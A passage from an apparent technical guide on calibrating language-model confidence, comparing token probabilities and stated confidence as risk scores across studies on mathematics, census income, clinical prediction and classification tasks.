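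- **RL-ARC** has the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. It penalizes differences between them when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, the ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.
- **CREDO**, from Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replaces the stated number with a label probability. After answering and discussing possible errors, the model chooses between two special tokens for high and low confidence. The score is the rescaled probability of the "high" token, which training adjusts directly to reduce its squared error.

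CREDO shows that a label probability read after reasoning can be informative if developers train it to predict whether the answer is right. In one mathematics run, this probability had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.174 and 0.820 for the stated confidence of a model trained with GRPO. When Fan and colleagues trained the same two tokens only through rewards, the AUROC was 0.869 but the ECE was 0.262, so the score was much better suited to ranking than to fixed cut-offs. CREDO's scores also allowed 372 different cut-offs on mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR's stated confidences.

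All these methods need training questions with checkable answers. A support desk could use closed tickets, but it would also need a model it can train. Except for CREDO, which uses special tokens, the methods calibrate a number that the model states, so a pipeline that still reads the probability of A after the reasoning may not benefit.

### Does calibration training reduce accuracy?

Several teams have compared RLCR with training that rewards only correct answers. The table shows their results on mathematics, with the ECE calculated from stated confidence.

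| Comparison | Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.315 | 0.145 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
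| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Calibration improved in every comparison. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of more than 7, and for Qwen3-8B they never exceeded 2.4 points. Model size may matter too. In single runs by Fan and colleagues, RLCR was 3.4 points more accurate than GRPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and about as accurate with a 4-billion-parameter one.

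The newer methods seem to avoid most of the loss in accuracy. RL-ARC came within 0.5 points of correctness-only training on both Qwen models but was 2.8 points behind on the Llama model. In the run where CREDO had an ECE of 0.094, its accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 71.7% for GRPO.

Part of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from the prompt. Ma and colleagues' GRPO model got 60.4% of questions right when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. This 3-point drop is larger than the 0.9-point gap between the GRPO and RLCR models when both had to state their confidence.

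## Can a token probability stand for the chance of a real event?

Calibration training for reasoning models is meant to make a model's confidence match how often its answers are right. Many automated systems instead need the chance of a real event, such as a patient having sepsis or a borrower defaulting.

Suppose the support desk's software prompts the model to predict whether a customer will cancel her subscription within a month, and 30% of customers with her history do. The model answers "No" with a token probability of 0.98, which is the probability that the text continues with "No". The probability that the customer cancels is 0.30, so the probability that the answer is right is 0.70.

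The last two numbers add up to one because "No" is a forecast of one of two outcomes. If the question were whether she is more likely to stay than to cancel, "Yes" would certainly be right, but she would still have a 0.30 chance of cancelling.

A probability that the model writes out is separate from its token probabilities. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives the example of a printed 70% probability of urgent intervention. That figure may differ from the probability of phrases that express urgency, and both may differ from the patient's actual risk.

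### Why a good answerer can be a poor estimator

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that these quantities differ even for an ideal model, because each belongs to a different task. A model that continues text should reproduce how often people write each continuation. If "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" in 80% of texts, the model should give it a probability of about 0.8. But if a user asks which word is most likely to come next, the best answer is "are" every time, so the model should give it a probability close to 1.

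How often people write something is also a poor guide to how often it happens. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention a banana's color when it is yellow. Similarly, if 10% of people say the Earth is flat, a model that has the scientific evidence should not give that claim a probability of 0.1.

When a model predicts an unseen outcome, its token probabilities match the chances of the event if its estimate of those chances is right and it chooses its answer at random in proportion to that estimate. Training for accuracy discourages choosing at random because, as in the RLHF example, always giving the most likely answer earns the most reward.

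Any guess about the roll of a fair die has a one in six chance of being right. A model that puts 0.92 on the 4 is therefore right as often as one that spreads its probability evenly, so rewarding accuracy does not push the model toward even probabilities. If the user only asks the model to roll a die, any face is a valid reply.

Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers call overconfidence is a category error, because there was no reason to expect the two distributions to match. This helps explain why the scores are usually too extreme, but a pipeline that treats 0.98 as a risk will make the same bad decision regardless. They propose having the model report the probability as its answer, which they call second-order prediction. Training the model for accuracy then doesn't push its answers toward extremes, because 0.30 is the accurate answer to a question about the chance of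 cancellation.

Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often badly calibrated, and that listing every possible outcome is impractical for long outputs. They think better models and ordinary training can fix these weaknesses, but that correcting token probabilities would require different data or a different loss function. Making those changes takes real work, but it is feasible. CREDO, for instance, changes the loss to train a token's probability directly, and Wagner and Abend themselves make an exception for separately trained probability estimators.

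### Events with known chances

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten scenarios where the right probabilities are easy to work out. They asked for each outcome five times in plain words and five times with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Every answer was valid, but the token probabilities never matched the theoretical ones. These are some of the averages for GPT-4.1:

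| Scenario | Theoretical probability | Plain prompt | Prompt that specifies randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.36 | 0.028 |

GPT-4.1 answered "heads" and "4" every time. A program that used it to simulate 1,000 fair coin flips would probably get about 999 heads. The probability of 0.028 for the date is ten times the correct value, but Toney-Wails and Wails count it as a near match because the difference is only about 0.02.

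The coin and the die are the clearest cases, since many of the other answers take several tokens. The DeepSeek figures are harder to interpret. On the plain die prompt, DeepSeek's average probability was 0.3, yet all five answers were 4. If 0.3 were the chance of drawing a 4, five 4s in a row would happen less than 1% of the time.

Both models could state the correct distributions in separate conversations, but the probabilities of their answers did not reflect this knowledge. The experiment had the models produce outcomes rather than forecast them, so it does not test how they would score a real risk.

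Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) came closer to real risks in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each one, such as the probability of lung cancer for smokers and for non-smokers. The researchers had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fill in the tables for 80 published networks from fields including healthcare and finance. They measured error as the KL divergence from the published values.

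Nafar and colleagues found that estimates based on token probabilities did worse than random numbers. When they asked for the probabilities in words instead, every model without built-in reasoning did better than a uniform guess, which gives each state the same probability. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Token probabilities that do worse than random can still contain information, because KL divergence heavily penalizes a near-zero probability for something that often happens. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. An estimate of 0.99 and 0.01 favors the right state but has a divergence of 0.60, compared with 0.13 for a uniform guess and an average of 0.44 for a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Such scores might still work when a system needs only the likelier state.

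Nafar and colleagues also combined the stated probabilities with data by treating each one as a small number of imaginary observations. If a model's stated probability is 0.20, the designer gives it the weight of ten cases, and three of five real cases are positive, the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 0.33. The combined estimates did better than those that started from a uniform guess, especially with only 3 to 30 data samples.

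### Predicting income from census records

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) report the most thorough test on real outcomes. They tested 17 models of that time on 160,000 records from the 2018 American Community Survey. In each prompt, they described one person by ten features, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether the person's income was below or above $50,000. The score was the rescaled probability of the higher-income label, averaged over both orders of the options to reduce any bias toward A or B.

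The prompt also specified that the person was a respondent in a 2018 US survey. This matters because the same description can correspond to different probabilities in different populations, and no single score can be calibrated for all of them.

Cruz and colleagues then repeated the test, asking for the probability as a number between 0 and 1. The table compares some of the models with two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

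| Model | ECE, A/B | AUROC, A/B | Accuracy, A/B | ECE, number | AUROC, number | Accuracy, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 74% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.82 | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 69% | 0.25 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 68% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 77% |
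| Yi 34B, base | 0.25 | 0.85 | 62% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.86 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.79 | 74% | | | |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.90 | 82% | | | |

Without any labelled examples, all the language models in the table ranked people well, with a higher AUROC than logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million records. But their scores were badly wrong as probabilities. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so always answering "below" would have been right 63% of the time. The tuned Llama 3 70B was right only 69% of the time with a cut-off of 0.5. Its Brier score of 0.27 was worse than the 0.23 from giving everyone a score of 0.37.

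Base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. For Llama 3 70B, average confidence was 0.07 below accuracy in the base version and 0.22 above it in the tuned version. Tuning raised the ECE in six of the eight pairs of models, all except Yi 34B and Mixtral 8x7B.

The poor results for base models do not necessarily contradict their good calibration on exam questions. The theoretical argument for calibration covers only questions that resemble the training data, and a list of census codes rewritten as a multiple-choice question probably does not.

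Asking for a number improved calibration for most tuned models but made ranking slightly worse. Cruz and colleagues suggest that ranking suffered from ties, since the models used only a few different numbers. GPT-4o mini improved the most among the models in the table, reaching an ECE of 0.05, but on other tasks with the same kind of prompt its ECE was 0.10 for public health insurance, 0.15 for commuting time, 0.22 for moving house and 0.23 for employment. At least one model was well calibrated on each task, but not always the same one. A team would therefore need some labelled cases to find out which model to trust, which removes part of the appeal of a model that needs no training data.

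### Different scores for the same chance

Cruz and colleagues also compared the scores of Asian, Black and white respondents, since the prompt included each person's race. With the tuned Mixtral 8x22B, a Black person's score was on average 0.17 lower than that of an Asian person with the same true chance of a high income. With the tuned Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13.

Suppose a system offers a service to everyone with a score of at least 0.5. If an Asian applicant scores 0.60, a Black applicant with the same chance of a high income would score about 0.43 with Mixtral and miss out. A correction that depends only on the score cannot fix this. If it is strictly increasing, it gives the two applicants different probabilities for the same true chance, so at least one is wrong.

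The other models had smaller gaps than these two, and some base models gave Black people scores that were too high relative to other groups. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict, and a team has to check it for the model and population it plans to use.

### Newer models

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) comes closest to a replication, covering 31 datasets but only two fairly small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The risk scores were again poorly calibrated, but on many datasets they were too high throughout or too low throughout, instead of too extreme at both ends. Predictions closer to 0 or 1 still tended to be more accurate, so the scores could help a system decide when to abstain.

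Results for models from late 2026 are mixed. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares token probabilities with the choices of human raters in political science studies. In single calls, the calibration error was 0.145 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.011 for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.071 for JEV, a system that returns a probability with each choice between named options. GPT-6 Luna matched JEV when the researchers averaged its scores over both orders of the options. Part of GPT-6 Luna's error may come from the interface, which leaves out unlikely tokens, so many of the model's probabilities are exactly 0 or 1.

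The Qwen result shows that a recent model's token probabilities can closely match how often people do something, but not that they would match the frequency of illness or default. Wagner and Abend also warn against treating the share of raters who choose a label as the chance that the label is correct.

Stated estimates can be accurate when the prompt contains relevant data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' success rates on the same tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But the plausible ranges the models gave contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks.

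### Predicting illness

Doctors use the pre-test probability, a patient's chance of having a disease as estimated before a test, to decide whether to order the test or start treatment. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to obtain this probability from the tuned models Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. They converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked the models whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure, with A for yes and B for no.

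The label probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.499, no better than chance. Asking the language models for a percentage gave 0.509. An XGBoost classifier trained on the same patients' records did better on all three diagnoses, and a classifier trained on the language models' internal representations did nearly as well as XGBoost for sepsis. The representations therefore contained useful information from the records that the label probabilities did not reflect, although the classifier trained on them had the advantage of learning from labelled patients.

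All the label probabilities were between 0.323 and 0.337, so a cut-off of 0.30 would flag every patient and a cut-off of 0.35 would flag none. Yet the reported ECE for sepsis was only 0.07, lower than the 0.09 for XGBoost. A nearly constant score can have a low ECE if it is close to the overall frequency, and 43% of the patients had sepsis. For heart failure, which 11% had, the ECE was 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama.

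These figures are not quite consistent, because scores of at most 0.337 and a frequency of 0.43 imply an ECE of at least 0.09. Scores this close together are also unusual for tuned models, and may be partly due to how the software extracted them. But compression alone would not explain the AUROC, because it would not change the order of the scores.

Later work found much better rankings when the prompt included examples. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the records and outcomes of 10 to 50 patients before asking about a new one. The models predicted deaths from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of acute leukemia. With ten examples, their AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.94, higher than that of conventional methods trained on the same ten patients. Most of this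 advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the measurements and the medical context, which suggests that it came from the models' medical knowledge.

The raw probabilities were again close to 0 or 1 and had very poor Brier scores. Corrections fitted to the example patients brought the scores to about the level of the best conventional methods, but Bigan and Dufour did not apply the same corrections to the conventional methods. The results also varied considerably from one set of examples to another. Bigan and Dufour work for the company TinyPred.

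Researchers disagree about how well language models predict clinical outcomes. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, found that language models did worse than models trained on local data. *ClinicRealm* challenges that view with results from newer models. In *TRIAGE* (2026), which measured how well models ranked positive cases at the top, GPT-5.1 scored 7 points below a specialized network on one set of patient records and 47 points below it on another. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that predictions of death after a brain hemorrhage varied substantially with the prompting strategy, and advises caution in reading the numbers as clinical risks.

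Training on real outcomes can make token probabilities usable as estimates of risk. If each training example pairs a patient's record with what happened to that patient, rather than with someone's guess, minimizing cross-entropy pushes the model to give each outcome a probability that matches its actual frequency. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes Lang1, a family of models fine-tuned on hospital data, whose probabilities were well calibrated on all five tasks tested. In *TRIAGE*, supervised training left an average ECE of 0.180 over five sets of records, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.038. On exam questions, by contrast, reinforcement learning often makes models overconfident.

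Even a model developed specifically to estimate risk can produce scores on the wrong scale. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) uses the probabilities of two tokens to estimate a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. Its raw scores averaged 0.213, but only about 6% of the patients developed the disease. The developers had to correct the scores before sorting patients into high, medium and low risk.

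### Why exam questions hide the problem

Most calibration tests use questions with one right answer. A model that has learned the answer should give it a probability of 1. Suppose one model gives every outcome its true chance, and another puts all its probability on the most likely outcome. The table compares them on exam questions that both can answer and on customers who each have a 30% chance of cancelling.

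| | Gives the true chance | Puts everything on the likeliest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions: accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Exam questions: ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellations: accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Cancellations: ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cancellations: Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The desk cannot distinguish the two models by their exam results or their accuracy on the cancellations. It has to compare each model's scores with how often customers cancel to see which model's scores it could use as the risk of cancellation.

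Exams reveal overconfidence when a model makes mistakes, as with Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, but it becomes harder to see as accuracy rises. A model that gives every answer a probability of 1 and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05. On the census records, even XGBoost misclassified about 18% of the people, because ten features do not determine a person's income. A language model with the same accuracy that gave only scores of 0 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.18.

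Cruz and colleagues tested this directly by varying how much information Mixtral 8x7B had about each person. They began with only place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income, and added two features at a time. Both the base and tuned versions of the model were less confident with less information, as they should be. But the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base version and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned version, so tuning spread the scores out regardless of how uncertain the outcome was.

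## Is a confidence the model states better than its token probability?

Tuned models' label probabilities are often too extreme, so some designers have the model state its confidence instead. On the census records, this improved most tuned models' calibration but not their rankings. Elsewhere, which score is better depends on the task, the metric and the text before the answer when the software reads the answer's token probability.

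### Ways to ask

*Just Ask for Calibration* includes prompts for most of the methods now in use. Adapted to the double-charge ticket, they might look like this:

| Method | Sample prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | "Is a refund due? Give your answer and the probability that it is right, from 0.0 to 1.0." | The number in the reply |
| Stated phrase | "Is a refund due? Give your answer and choose a confidence from this list: almost certain, likely, unlikely, almost no chance." | A value assigned to the phrase |
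| Several guesses | "Which option fits this ticket? Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is right." | The higher number |
| P(True) | "Proposed answer: a refund is due. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False?" | The label probability of A |
| Agreement | "Is a refund due? Give only the answer." (sent ten times) | The share of replies with the most common answer |

The model can state its confidence as a number, either in the same reply as its answer or when asked in a second message. If it uses a phrase instead, the phrase has to be converted to a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* based these numbers either on a survey of 123 people or on how often each phrase accompanied a right answer on separate questions. The idea of asking the model for several guesses comes from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

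P(True), proposed by Kadavath and colleagues, is itself a token probability. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models check an answer, the same kind of score was higher if the answer appeared to be the model's own.

### An early disagreement

In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* compared ways of measuring confidence in five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a set of science questions, GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.256 for the probability of its answer, 0.234 for the confidence it stated, and 0.065 for the confidence it stated when it gave four guesses. On trivia questions, the three figures were 0.140, 0.068 and 0.054.

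Many commercial models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers in that comparison drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the baseline. The experiment therefore showed that stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers, but it did not compare stated confidence with the token probabilities a pipeline would read.

Stated confidence was not consistently better than agreement for choosing which questions to answer. The researchers measured this by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. On the science questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.744 with a stated number and 0.752 with agreement. Claude 1 did much worse with a stated number, scoring 0.663 compared with 0.786 with agreement.

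Xiong and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024. According to Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Xiong's team found that agreement among a model's answers did better than its stated confidence. Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence on less common questions.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons, which used 15 ways of obtaining a probability. Six used a prompt that asked for confidence, and nine used one that didn't. For four of the 15, the paper did not fully specify the text before the answer.

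### The same answer in different contexts

To measure how much that text matters, Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The models answered in a few words, without answer options, and stated a probability in the same reply.

The researchers then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the context in which they measured the answer's token probability. For answers with several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The first context was the bare question followed by "Answer:". The second moved "Answer:" to the start of the model's turn. The third was the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, with the answer where the model had written it.

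| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the model's turn | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence appears to rank answers better than token probability when the token probability is read after the bare question, but worse when it is read after the original prompt, even though the answers are the same. Switching between these two contexts changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations under AUROC and in 8 under ECE, counting only cases where the 95% intervals in both contexts excluded a tie.

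The average ECE hardly changed, but the direction of the error reversed. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question, below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. In the original prompt it was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20. A cut-off chosen in one context would therefore be badly wrong in the other. Isotonic regression did not solve this problem. When Kim and Kang fitted it in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was on average 0.12 to 0.15 worse than when they fitted and applied it in the same context.

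### Why the order changed

Since the AUROC rose, the original prompt must have affected how the probabilities ranked the answers, not only their scale. This is probably because a chat model given only a question often replies in a full sentence. The probability of a short answer then depends both on how likely the model is to begin with a short answer and on how likely it is to choose that particular one when it does.

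Suppose a model gives a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another, each one token long. An instruction to reply with only a short answer raises the chance of that format to 0.95 for both:

| | Chance of a short reply to the bare question | Chance of this answer, given a short reply | Token probability, bare question | Token probability, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
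| Right answer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| Wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.380 |

When the prompt is only the question, the wrong answer ranks higher because the model is more likely to use a short format. The instruction removes most of that difference, and the right answer then ranks higher.

Kim and Kang's other tests fit this explanation. Replacing the bare question with an instruction to give only a short guess, which did not mention confidence, raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Adding the request for a probability to an otherwise complete prompt raised the average token score from 0.663 to 0.732 but left the AUROC almost unchanged.

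The researchers also repeated the experiment with answers that the models wrote under the short-guess instruction. Token probabilities ranked these answers best when measured in the prompt that produced them, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question. A pipeline that scores a model's own answers should therefore take the probability from the prompt that produced them.

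The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker when the models chose among lettered options, as the support desk's model does. Both prompts then asked for a letter, and switching between them changed the AUROC gap between stated confidence and token probability by only 0.043 on average. It never changed which of the two had the higher AUROC. Calibration was less stable, and for Qwen3.5-9B the ECE gap changed by 0.343 on the science questions.

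### Rating an answer from elsewhere

Some pipelines have a model rate an answer that another model or a person wrote. Kim and Kang tested this setup by inserting an answer into the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. On average, the model's stated confidence was just 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 22% of pairs, it was higher for the wrong answer.

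Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. The trivia dataset lists several acceptable forms of each answer. The standard form received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were right. That alternative received slightly less confidence than the plausible wrong answers. If the support desk checks replies drafted by staff, it would need to test the scores on staff replies, because results from the model's own answers may not apply to them.

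### Eight values for 872 reviews

Models also tend to repeat the same few stated confidences. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B labeled 872 movie-review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values: 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%. It stated 95% for more than half of the excerpts.

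This limits where a designer can put a cut-off. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible cut-off rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A team that needed 98% accuracy would have to send another 16% of the reviews to staff, because the first cut-off falls 0.1 percentage points short.

Ties also affect comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share rejected. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system rejects everything. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always states 95%. Because every case has the same score, the system can only accept them all or reject them all. A straight line between those two points gives an area of 0.90, which wrongly suggests that the score helps identify errors. A stepwise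 curve, which stays at 0.80 until every case is rejected, gives 0.80.

Many published evaluations draw the straight line, often because a common software function does so by default. The choice changed the ranking of five methods on four classification tasks:

| Method (Qwen3-32B) | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
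| Stated number | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Label probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Agreement among four samples can take only a few values, so using straight lines overstates its performance the most. Label probabilities rarely tie, so their result stays the same. The pattern was similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where agreement fell from first of four methods to last.

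### Weighting the digits

A stated "95" hides how close the model came to writing another number. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover this information by averaging over the possible digits, weighted by their token probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95 for each of two tickets. On the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.70, 8 with 0.20 and 7 with 0.10, which contributes 63 + 16 + 7 = 86. The units digit is 5 with probability 0.80 and 0 with 0.20, which adds 4, for a probability-weighted score of 90. On the second, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with 0.05, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.90 and 0 with 0.10. Its score is 89.5 + 4.5 = 94, which breaks the tie.

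The formula is an approximation because the interface returns units-digit probabilities only for the tens digit the model wrote. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing 90 and a 40% chance of writing 85. The true average is 88. If the model writes 90, the units digit is 0 and the formula gives (0.6 × 90) + (0.4 × 80) + 0 = 86. The method also requires a tokenizer that treats each digit as a separate token and a special rule for 100, which the formula would otherwise treat as 10.

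On SST-2, weighting the digits by their token probabilities increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. The system could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. Across the four tasks, weighting raised the stepwise area from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four stated numbers, with a quarter of the compute.

The other metrics improved much less. AUROC went from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer scores were still badly calibrated. Asking for two guesses did better on both, with an AUROC of 0.689 and an ECE of 0.202. It also works with models that return no token probabilities.

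### High confidence on hard questions

Small models can state high confidence even when they are usually wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with up to ten options per question. After each answer, they sent a second message asking the model for its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B was right 16% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 94%.

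Label probabilities were also too high, but by less. Their ECE ranged from 0.085 to 0.497, compared with 0.608 to 0.783 for stated confidence. The difference depends partly on whether the software rescales the label probabilities, which changed the ECE by an average of 0.149 across all the tests. Every model remained overconfident when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

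On four easier tasks, including sentiment and news topics, neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better calibrated, so the poor results on MMLU-Pro do not show that stated confidence is always worse. The MMLU-Pro results also measure only calibration, not how well either score ranked the answers.

A pipeline also has to extract the stated confidence from the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee could do this for only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies with one wording of the sentiment question, but for 98.8% with another, although the request for confidence was identical. Asking for a percentage raised the rate for the first wording to 32%. A team that averaged the failure rate over several wordings might find it tolerable and miss that one prompt produced almost no usable scores.

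### How models arrive at a stated confidence

There is little reason to collect both a model's stated confidence and its token probability if the first only restates the second. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it does by altering activations, the numbers a network computes at each token before producing its output. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

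In one test, researchers copied the activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer to the line break just after a high-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Copying in the opposite direction raised it. Changing the token after the line break had no such effect.

In another test, the researchers blocked parts of the network from using information at earlier tokens. Cutting off the final position, where the model states its confidence, from the question and answer had little more effect than a control. Cutting it off from the line break changed the stated digit in up to 21% of cases, about twice the control rate. These results suggest that the model forms an assessment just after answering and retrieves it when asked for a confidence.

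Stated confidence overlaps only slightly with token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations at the line break explained 38%. The answer's average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

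*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on four-option factual questions. In GPT-4o and three other models, temperature-scaled probabilities of the answer labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The two scores correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

When the researchers let the models decline to answer, stated confidence and label probabilities each helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after accounting for the other. Stated confidence therefore contains information about what the model will do that its label probabilities lack, but this doesn't show that it better predicts whether the answer is right.

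In small models, the stated confidence may leave out useful information that exists inside the model. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's stated confidences on trivia were at the top of the scale. The stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.805.

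Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The first attempt failed because it excluded questions where the most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. Including those questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. The model now stated 5% or 95% almost every time, and these answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. Its accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the original ten-sample score, but that score requires the answer key because it counts correct samples. A live system could measure only how often the samples agree.

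### Choosing by task and metric

The table shows which score did better on average in each kind of test. A dash means the study did not make a comparable measurement.

| Task | Better ranking | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers, token probability read after the bare question (Kim and Kang) | Stated confidence | Token probability |
| The same answers, token probability read in the original prompt (Kim and Kang) | Token probability | Token probability |
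| Factual questions with four options (Kumaran and colleagues) | Label probability | – |
| Exam questions with up to ten options, small models (Karmakar and Chatterjee) | – | Label probability |
| Sentiment, topic and product labels (Merdjanovska and colleagues) | Stated confidence | Stated confidence |
| The same labels after reasoning (Merdjanovska and colleagues) | Stated confidence | Stated confidence |

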